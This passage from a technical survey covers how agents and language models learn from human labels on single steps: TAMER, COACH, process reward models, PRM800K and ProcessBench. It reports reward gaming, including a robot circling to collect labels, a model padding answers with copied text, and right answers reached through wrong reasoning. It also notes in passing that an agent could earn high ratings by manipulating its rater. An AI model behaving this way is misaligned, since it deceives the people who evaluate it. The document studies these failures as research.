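With comparisons and rankings, the learner has to infer which actions made one trajectory better than another. A person watching an agent live can instead label individual steps, pressing one key for a good action and another for a bad one. Each label can change what the agent does a moment later.

### TAMER: predict the label, then act on it

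Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has to trace a reward back to actions it may have taken long before. A human rater can anticipate many of an action's later effects. For example, someone who sees a Tetris piece leave a hole knows that the hole will cause trouble many pieces later, and can press the negative key at once. Knox and Stone therefore treat each label as a judgment that already accounts for the action's later effects, so the learner only needs a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the label for any state and action.

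The program repeats three steps:

1. It reads the label $h$ that the rater has given since the last time step, positive for praise and negative for criticism.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it compares $h$ with the model's prediction for the labelled action and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If $h$ is zero, it changes nothing, because the rater may have looked away or may already be satisfied.
3. It predicts the label for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

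The agent never tries actions at random. If it keeps taking a bad action, the rater keeps criticising it until that action's predicted label falls below another's and the agent switches. Knox and Stone found that this gave enough exploration in their tasks, though it can fail when the rater doesn't know about a good action.

The Tetris agent acted less than once a second, so each press clearly belonged to one action. Their other task, Mountain Car, was faster. A simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out, and it acts about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a rater reacts, the car has already taken other actions. TAMER assumes that the rater meant one recent step, and gives each step a credit equal to the probability that it was the one:

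$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx .$$

Here $f$ is the distribution of the rater's reaction delay, and step $i$ lasted from $t_i$ to $t_{i-1}$ seconds before the key press. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the rater presses a key just as a step ends, the credits are as follows.

| Step, in seconds before the press | Credit |
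|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 |

The model compares the label with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for these steps, and corrects each step in proportion to its credit. This leaves some ambiguity about which action the rater meant, but only among three steps instead of a whole clip.

Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents and told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while the other methods in the comparison had cleared five at most. Most of the raters stopped giving labels by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. However, the best methods that learn from the score alone clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

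The results in Mountain Car, with 19 raters, were similar but less dramatic. The agents did better than a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five episodes and about as well afterwards. In both tasks, the labels mainly sped up early learning.

### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

Knox and Stone used a linear model with hand-designed features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used a deep network instead and trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. Before collecting any human labels, they trained one part of the network to compress two successive images into 100 numbers. The labels were then needed only to train a small network that took those numbers as input. The program also stored every label and trained on it repeatedly.

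Nine people each practised for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 labels. After 7 minutes of training, the agents' average score passed the raters' own average at the game. After 15 minutes, it passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents beat their own rater, and the other three did about as well. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms in the same 15 minutes. Several such algorithms score only 35 to 70 points out of 270 even after days of training.

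How well the agents did clearly depended on the model of the reaction delay. Raters tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues spread the credit evenly over delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which put about half of it on actions more than two seconds old. The agents did worse with a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which peaks at a fraction of a second. That distribution puts only about 1% of the credit on actions more than two seconds old, so most of the credit went to whatever the agent did while the ball was rolling.

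In Bowling, raters who wait for the pins to fall judge the outcome of a throw more than the throw itself. This works because the outcome appears within seconds. Warnell and colleagues tested only this game, so their result doesn't show how well people can label actions whose effects take minutes to appear.

### What does a label mean?

A press of the positive key could mean at least three things. To define them, let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might take in that state, and let $Q^*$ be $Q^\pi$ for the best possible policy.

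| Reading | What the label measures | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | $r(s,a)$ | Maximise the sum of all future labels |
| Long-run value | $Q^*(s,a)$ | Take the action with the highest predicted label |
| Advantage | $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ | Take praised actions more often and criticised ones less often |

TAMER uses the second reading. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes a TAMER label as the value of an action under a fixed ideal policy, so the label doesn't depend on how well the agent currently behaves.

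The first reading looks like the natural one for reinforcement learning, but it can go badly wrong. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup from square A through B and C to a table. A fourth square, D, leads from C back to A. The rater gives these labels:

| Move | Label |
|---|---|
| A to B | +1 |
| B to C | +1 |
| C to the table | +1 |
| C to D | −1 |
| D to A | 0 |

Every label is sensible. The direct route earns 3 and ends the task. But a lap from A through B, C and D back to A earns $1 + 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$, so a robot that makes four laps before it delivers the cup earns $4 + 3 = 7$. If the robot treats the labels as rewards and has enough time, its best plan is to keep circling.

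The other two readings avoid this. At C, a TAMER agent compares +1 for the table with −1 for D and goes to the table. An agent using the advantage reading becomes more likely to go to the table each time the rater praises that move. To prevent circling under the reward reading, the rater would have to choose labels that add up to zero or less around every possible loop. Potential shaping guarantees this by construction, but a person who reacts to one move at a time is unlikely to manage it.

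The first two readings can differ in a single setting, the discount $\gamma$ on future labels. TAMER in effect sets it to 0. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes VI-TAMER, a variant that sets $\gamma$ close to 1 and so adds up predicted labels far into the future. In the example, circling becomes worthwhile once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.87.

The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the central theoretical contribution of this line of work is recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. It also describes a method by Griffith and colleagues, close to the second reading, that treats each label as evidence about which action is right.

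### Evidence that labels depend on the agent's policy

The second and third readings differ once the agent starts to improve. Suppose the robot can lift the cup in three ways, with long-run values of 1 for a jerky lift, 2 for a hesitant one and 3 for a steady one. Under the value reading, these labels stay the same throughout training. Under the advantage reading, they depend on what the robot usually does:

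| Usual lift | Label for jerky | Label for hesitant | Label for steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerky | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Hesitant | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Steady | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Raters praise a hesitant lift if they are used to jerky ones and criticize it if they are used to steady ones. They also praise a steady lift less as the robot comes to do it regularly. Knox and Stone had suspected that raters raise their standards in this way, but they didn't test it.

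In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain squares. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the squares but isn't the shortest. Participants labelled each move on a scale from −50 to 50.

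For the first move of the third round, the average label was +9.8 from people with a bad dog, −18.3 from people with an alright dog and −10.8 from people with a good dog. The move was the same in all three groups, so the labels depended on what people had seen the dog do before. This is strong evidence against the assumption that labels are independent of the agent's current policy.

The experiment is weaker evidence that labels equal the advantage. If they did, people with an alright dog would have given labels of about zero, because the dog was only doing what it always did, and people with a good dog would have given the most negative labels. But both groups gave negative labels, with no significant difference between them. MacGlashan and colleagues also told participants how good the dog was, which may have made them pay more attention to changes in its behaviour.

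Later work has tended to treat human feedback as a measure of advantage without testing that interpretation again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies it to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) offers indirect support from a dataset of live labels by 50 people. The same rater often gave very different labels to clips that looked nearly identical but came from at least 100 time steps apart. Rising standards would explain this, but so would lapses of attention. The clips are only three frames long, so the rater may also have been responding to something that happened earlier. The finding is evidence against treating a label as a fixed property of an action, but it doesn't show why labels change.

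### COACH: let the label adjust the policy directly

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for labels that depend on the policy, which they call COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the advantage of each action and use it to adjust the policy. COACH uses the rater's label in place of that estimate. After a label $f$ on action $a$ in state $s$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

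$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A positive label makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. No reward model is involved. If the labels equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a variant of the algorithm. Real raters can only estimate the advantage, because they have to guess the agent's policy from its behaviour.

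MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The algorithm applied each label to the action taken six steps (0.2 seconds) earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. For labels of +1 or −1, the weight halved with about every half second further back in time. For a label of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the rater could use that label to praise a whole sequence.

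With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. To teach one, the rater first trained the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave a +4 when it arrived. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that the rater built from parts. The rater was one of the paper's authors and knew how to use COACH's features, so this is more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

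TAMER also forgot things it had learned, because it treats each label as a value to predict. In one test, the rater used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The rater praised it once, and it then moved forward. Suppose the model had predicted a label of 4 for staying and 3 for moving. A single press is a label of 1, so an update that moves the prediction for staying halfway to the label lowers it to 2.5, below the prediction for moving. Under COACH, praise always makes the praised action more likely.

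### Comparing two actions in the same state

A rater can also compare an action with another that the agent could have taken in the same state. If the robot is holding the cup just above the table, the rater might choose between lowering it by two centimetres and lowering it by ten. The Bradley–Terry model works here too, with the long-run values $Q(s,a)$ and $Q(s,a')$ in place of the summed scores.

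Subtracting $V(s)$ from both values leaves their difference unchanged, so it no longer matters whether the rater has the value of an action in mind or its advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. Rising standards also matter less, because the rater applies the same standard to both actions. However, the answer doesn't show whether either action is good.

Labelling single actions removes the credit assignment problem that comes with comparing trajectories, because each label applies to a known action. But a rater who compares actions usually has to imagine what would have followed the action the agent did not take, instead of seeing both trajectories.

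People often make such comparisons without being asked. Someone who stops a robot and shows it a different move implies that theirs is better. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) studied what a learner should conclude from such a correction. It could copy the person's action exactly, or it could learn only that this action is better than the robot's. Their method, CLIC, infers a region of acceptable actions, which lie closer to the person's action than to the robot's.

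They compared the three options on four simulated robot tasks, with a scripted expert in place of a person. In one version the expert showed the right action, and in the other it showed only the direction in which the robot should change its action. The table gives average success rates.

| What the learner concludes | Method | Exact action shown | Only direction shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy this action | Diffusion Policy | 96% | 2% |
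| This action is better than the robot's | PVP | 11% | 3% |
| Actions in this region are acceptable | CLIC | 95% | 93% |

(The averages for PVP come from its scores on the four tasks. The paper itself gives 6.6% in both cases.)

The pairwise method did badly because a robot's action is a set of continuous numbers. Comparing two actions gives little information about the countless others, and a flexible policy can rank the pair correctly while still giving poor actions high probability. The problem is smaller for policies that draw actions from a simple bell curve, because each comparison shifts the centre of the curve towards better actions. A version of CLIC that trains such policies on pairs of actions succeeded about 83% of the time when the expert showed the exact action.

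Showing the direction of a change can also be easier than showing the right action. *CueLearner* (2025) collects these directional hints through multiple-choice inputs. According to the paper, they are almost as simple to give as a good-or-bad label but more informative.

### Recent experiments with live labels

Most early experiments had few participants, but for *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people with no training in the method. The raters gave a continuous score between −1 and 1 while they watched, by moving a mouse over a window rather than pressing keys. GUIDE shifts the scores by a fixed delay of one or two seconds, depending on the game, and adds them to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, it trains a model to predict the scores, and this model provides them when the person stops.

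With 10 minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents' success rate in two maze games was up to 30% higher than the same algorithm's without feedback. In a simplified version of Bowling, feedback helped only slightly. GUIDE also did much better in the mazes than a version of Deep TAMER that Zhang and colleagues had adapted to continuous actions. But the Deep TAMER agents learned only from the human scores, while GUIDE also used the game's reward, so we can't tell from this comparison which way of interpreting the labels is better.

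GUIDE treats the scores as rewards, which is what made the robot with the cup go in circles. The maze games happen to prevent this because the agent loses 1 point at each step and the human score is never above 1, so no loop can earn a positive total.

Ji and Chen used the recordings from these 50 people to train better reward models, without collecting any new labels. They compared scores only within five-second windows, because a rater's standards may drift over 10 minutes but probably not over a few seconds. Each window holds 10 scores, which make 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score wins, but a small difference counts as a tie. They then trained a Bradley–Terry model on the pairs.

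For the 15 raters who did best on a set of cognitive tests, this worked better in all three games than predicting the raw scores. For all 50 raters, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one of the mazes. Ji and Chen got the best results when they trained a separate model for each person and had all 50 models vote on each pair. In both mazes, agents trained this way beat agents that learned from a detailed reward designed by experts. The vote requires feedback from all 50 raters, which adds up to more than eight hours for each maze game.

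In all these studies, watching the agent was the rater's only job. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) studied people who had other work to do. Their 44 participants sorted crates in virtual reality for up to 15 minutes while a robot carried crates around them. They gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance. The system asked 21 of them for a label after every third crate the robot delivered, and the other 23 gave labels whenever they chose.

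People who answered prompts gave 9.2 labels on average, 93% of them positive. Those who chose their own moments gave 5.2, 78% of them positive, but their labels much more closely matched how safe they later said they had felt. Answering more prompts didn't measurably increase mental effort. The prompts came just after the robot had finished a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. Coroiu and colleagues did not train a robot on the labels, so the study doesn't show which set would have trained it better. It suggests that a busy person will give a handful of labels in the time that Deep TAMER's raters gave about a thousand.

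Some recent systems for real robots don't ask people to label steps. In *USER* (2026), when an operator supplies the reward, they give a single label for success or failure. *HIL-UMI* (2026) trains a robot on human demonstrations and uses a learned model to label the advantage of the demonstrated actions as high or low.

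## Labels on single steps of written reasoning

A written solution stays on the page, so a rater can check one step before reading the next, whereas a rater labelling a moving robot has a second or two to react. Much of the research on step labels for language models uses mathematics, where a program can usually check the final answer. This lets researchers compare step labels with outcome labels on the same solutions, but it also means that the alternative to step labels is feedback that needs no rater.

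### What counts as a step

Suppose pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack, and a shop takes 25% off. How much do 12 pens cost? The answer is £6. A language model writes this:

| Step | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twelve pens make four packs. | good |
| 2 | Four packs cost 4 × £2 = £8. | good |
| 3 | The discount is 25% of £8, which is £4. | bad |
| 4 | The pens cost £8 − £4 = £4. | ? |

Written reasoning has no natural unit like a robot's time step. Researchers usually split it at line breaks, so the steps depend on how the model lays out its text. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that this split some solutions into fragments too short to judge and left others as long paragraphs containing several inferences. They had a language model redivide every solution into logically complete steps before experts labelled the steps. Lightman and colleagues avoided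 the problem by first training their model to write one step per line.

Step 4 is also hard to label. The subtraction is correct but starts from a wrong number, so raters could reasonably call the step good or bad. This is one reason to stop labelling at the first error, as both of these teams did. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also asked raters for the first major mistake, but then counted every later step as incorrect, so a step's label showed whether everything up to that point was right rather than whether that step was right.

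A step can also be correct without bringing the solution any closer, such as "Twelve is an even number." To deal with this, Lightman and colleagues gave raters three labels. A positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral one is correct and easy to check but makes no progress, and anything else is negative. In an early phase, raters built solutions one step at a time from the model's suggestions, and some got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable. The team then switched to labelling solutions that the model had already finished.

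Uesato and colleagues counted dead ends as major mistakes. Their definition included any step the solver would have to undo to reach the answer, even if the step was true. Judging this is harder than checking arithmetic, because the rater has to know whether the solver could still get to the answer from there.

### From step scores to a ranking

A process reward model is usually a language model with a small change to its output. It reads the problem and the solution, and at the end of each step it gives a probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is good. Training minimises

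$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Suppose the model gives the first three steps about the pens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The loss is $0.11 + 0.22 + 0.92 = 1.24$, and most of it comes from the third step. If each step's log-odds are a free parameter, the slopes are −0.1, −0.2 and +0.6, so an update lowers the score of the bad step and slightly raises the other two. A pairwise comparison would have moved all the steps in the same direction by the same amount.

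An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution. Lightman and colleagues train theirs to predict, at every word of a solution, whether the final answer is correct. They use the prediction at the last word as the score for the whole solution.

The standard test of either model is *best-of-N*. A language model writes $N$ solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's answer. A process reward model needs a rule for combining its step scores into one score for the whole solution. One rule is to multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is right if errors are independent. Another is to use the lowest step score.

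| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, six sound steps | 0.96, 0.95, 0.97, 0.94, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| B, three steps, one doubtful | 0.98, 0.88, 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| C, three steps, one wrong | 0.97, 0.10, 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Both rules reject C. The minimum picks A, while the product picks B, because multiplying penalises A for having more steps. The choice of rule made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. When their model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, counting neutral steps as good. Counting them as bad, it solved 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the minimum.

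### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Another attempt at the pen problem might read, "Twelve divided by two is six, so the pens cost £6." The answer is right but the reasoning is nonsense, so a check of the answer alone labels the solution correct. A model trained on such labels learns to write more solutions like it.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They reported both the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the *trace error*, which is the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step.

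They trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. One learned only from final answers, by writing many solutions and training on those that reached the correct answer. The other imitated solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Trace error |
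|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, but far more of those answers had bad reasoning behind them. This is good evidence that checking answers alone can miss poor reasoning. It is weaker evidence for step labels, because the first four rows use none. Only the last two rows compare the two kinds of reward model directly, and they differ by less than one percentage point on both measures. The trace error rates are also uncertain. For the process reward model, the rate is 0.5% if both raters must find an error and 6.5% if one is enough.

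Raters labelled the steps of 1,560 solutions, which gave only 9,856 step labels for training the process reward model. The model started from the parameters of the outcome reward model.

The outcome reward model also judged steps surprisingly well. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to check steps without step labels because recognising a sound step is easier for a language model than computing the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. In other tasks, an agent can get a high rating by behaving badly, for example by manipulating the person who rates it.

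### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. They took problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and solutions from a model based on GPT-4. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Raters saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular method.

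About 95% of the labels came from ten rounds in which raters mostly saw convincing solutions with wrong answers. The team retrained the reward model between rounds. In these rounds, 13% of the solutions reached the correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because most failed solutions begin well. An outcome label would have marked the correct steps in a failed solution as failures along with the incorrect one.

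The process reward model reached the 78.2% mentioned above on 500 held-out problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of candidate solutions rose. The pattern was similar on 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. With 100 candidates per question, the process reward model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

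This comparison isn't clean, because the two models trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model had roughly ten times as many, chosen at random, while the process reward model had the carefully selected ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the large process reward model played the rater and labelled solutions for smaller models. They gave identical solutions three kinds of label:

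- step labels up to the first step that the large model rejected;
- one label per solution, "correct" if the large model accepted every step;
- one label per solution, "correct" if the final answer was right.

Step labels worked best at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. The second kind beat the third because it catches solutions like the one that got £6 by dividing pens by pounds. The same judge supplied the first two kinds, so the difference between them shows how much it helps to locate the error. This comparison is the study's most direct evidence for step labels. Its weakness is that the judge was a model, whose judgements may be easier for a smaller language model to imitate than a person's.

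The experiment may also explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference between step labels and outcome labels. A small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them.

Whether step labels are worth the effort depends on how much work outcome labels would take. Lightman and colleagues argue that a rater without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its location takes little extra work. When there is an answer key, as in MATH, outcome labels don't require a human rater.

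### Marking errors in ordinary prose

Most texts, unlike calculations, don't fail at a single step. An answer to a factual question may contain one false sentence and one irrelevant clause and also leave out something important. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to highlight irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, separately highlight false or unverifiable statements, and note any missing information. The raters often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which clause or sentence contained it. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to judge the relevance of each clause, another the factual accuracy of each sentence, and a third the completeness of the whole answer.

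The first two models give +1 when they predict no error and −1 when they predict an error. With the default weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, a one-clause sentence that is relevant but false earns $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$. The language model receives this reward as soon as it finishes the sentence.

The same workers also compared whole answers, so this is one of the few studies to compare two feedback formats that take the same amount of human time. In about six minutes per question, a worker could either mark the errors in one answer or judge all six pairs among four answers. Wu and colleagues trained a language model on each kind of feedback and asked raters to compare the two models' answers to 200 new questions. The model trained on marked errors gave the more complete answer 19.5% of the time and the less complete one 9.5% of the time, and the two tied on the rest. It also made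 fewer factual and relevance errors. On overall quality, raters preferred its answer on 61 questions, preferred the other model's on 49 and rated the two equal on 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One reason for the gains may be that reward models are more accurate when they judge a single defined quality. The model trained on whole-answer preferences predicted held-out human choices correctly 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its comparisons.

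Splitting the reward into parts creates new ways for a model to earn it. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179 because the language model copied large amounts of text from its sources. It still received a positive reward for each true sentence, and nothing penalised the padding. Wu and colleagues also had to choose how to weight the parts, since a higher weight on relevance made answers shorter, less complete and less factual.

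A second experiment in the same paper separates the timing of a reward from its content. The task was to continue a text without toxic language, and an existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward. One version scored only the finished text, while the other rewarded each sentence by how much adding it lowered the classifier's toxicity score. These changes add up to the score of the whole text, apart from a constant, so the two versions have the same return in the sense of potential shaping. Yet the average worst-case toxicity was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with a single reward at the end. The sentence rewards helped by showing the learner sooner which sentence was responsible, not by adding any judgement about the finished text.

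### Labels from rollouts

Labelling steps in mathematics requires raters who can follow the reasoning. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces these raters with *rollouts*, continuations that a model writes from a given point. To label a step, a "completer" model finishes the solution eight times from that step, and a program checks the eight answers. The soft label is the fraction of answers that are right, and the hard label is 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise.

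Suppose six of eight continuations from step 2 of the pen problem reach £6. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. From step 3, where the discount is wrong, one of eight continuations corrects the mistake and still reaches £6. The soft label falls to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, which wrongly marks the step as good. The opposite error happens on difficult problems, where a correct step gets a 0 because the completer can't finish.

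In the terms used for live control, a rollout label estimates a step's long-run value, meaning how likely the completer is to reach the right answer from there. A human rater of written solutions mostly judges whether the step is correct. A true remark that leads the completer into a dead end therefore gets a low rollout label, even though a rater checking for errors would accept it. A wrong step can get a high label if the completer still tends to reach the right answer after it.

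Wang and colleagues checked their labels against human ones on 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, and using more continuations made them less accurate. This makes sense, because a completer that recovers from a bad step 10% of the time has a $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, and a 57% chance in eight.

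The labels were still useful. When the language model LLaMA2-70B wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, a process reward model trained on the labels chose a correct solution for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. With solutions from another model, DeepSeek-67B, the process reward model beat majority voting by only 1.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also used the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. Outcome scores raised it to 31.3%.

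In these tests, reward models trained on rollout labels did better than those trained on PRM800K's human labels. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large, and that PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which look different from the ones the reward model had to judge. The result therefore doesn't show that a rollout label is better than a human label on the same step.

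Rollouts replace human work with computing. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations. *SCAN* (2025) treats the amount of computing and the noise in the labels as the method's two main problems.

### Human and automatic labels on the same test

Best-of-N tests only whether a reward model picks solutions with right answers. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team designed ProcessBench to test whether a model can find the first error in a solution. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad mathematics. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared it free of errors. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed on the label. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on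 correct ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

The experts' labels also show that a right final answer becomes a less reliable sign of correct reasoning as problems get harder. This table gives the share of right-answer solutions that contained a wrong step.

| Source of problems | Right answer, flawed reasoning |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
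| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% |

Rollout labelling counts every right answer as evidence of good steps, so its labels should be worse on these problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources, including a larger language model asked to judge each step directly.

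| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best of 8, average accuracy | ProcessBench score | ProcessBench score, Omni-MATH only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 44.3 |

Training on human labels gave by far the best results for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The results also transferred well to olympiad problems, although every problem in PRM800K comes from MATH. On best-of-8 the differences were small. The model trained on the larger set of rollout labels scored highest, but all four models did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

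Part of the explanation is that best-of-8 scores only the final answer, so a good process reward model loses a point when it rejects a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also found signs that several published process reward models had come to behave much like outcome reward models. In more than 40% of solutions, these models gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer appears.

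The best way to combine the scores also depends on the source of the labels. If a model has learned from rollouts, a score of 0.8 at each of three steps means the chance of a right answer has stayed at 80%. Multiplying the scores gives 0.51, which is too low because it counts the same 20% chance of a wrong answer three times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for such models, and that the product or minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a language model judge. In the ranking table above, choosing by the last score would have selected C, the solution with the wrong step.

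They then combined the two automatic methods by discarding every example where rollouts and the language model judge disagreed about the location of the first error. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They used this filter on a larger scale to build a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on PRM800K. On best-of-8 it reached 67.6%, finally ahead of majority voting.

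Human labels were therefore more useful per example than automatic ones, but a large enough set of filtered automatic labels gave better results without further work by raters. A general reasoning model may not need special step labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to find the first error.

Training on step labels still helps with this task in more recent work. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with a new method beat an ordinary process reward model on ProcessBench by 9.2%. The Qwen model, which had much more step-level training data, was still the best overall, and a model trained on pseudo-labels did very badly.

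### Steps that use tools

A language model that uses tools writes a search query or a short program, reads the result and decides what to do next. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of work, with 485 tasks that require several dependent tool calls and 1,731 step labels.

Tool calls have clearer boundaries than prose, but the designer still has to choose which unit to label. A single call consists of a thought, the choice of a tool and the input to that tool, and the raters marked each of the three as correct or incorrect. When something was incorrect, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version. The steps after an error therefore build on correct ones and can be given meaningful labels, which first-error labelling doesn't provide. But the rater has to write the correct step as well as reject the wrong one.

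Nath and colleagues used the human labels for testing, and had a language model do the labelling and rewriting to train reward models. Process reward models put a correct attempt first 19% more often than outcome reward models did for attempts from a base model, and 11% more often for attempts from a fine-tuned one. This suggests that judging steps is useful outside mathematics too, but we can't learn much from it about what human labels would add, because the training labels came from a machine.

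### Step scores as rewards

Choosing among finished solutions puts limited pressure on a reward model. Reinforcement learning puts much more, since the policy keeps changing in whatever direction earns a higher score. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, some of whose researchers had worked on Math-Shepherd, published the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The team trained it mainly by checking final answers. Their paper lists process reward models among the approaches that hadn't worked for them, for three reasons:

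1. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
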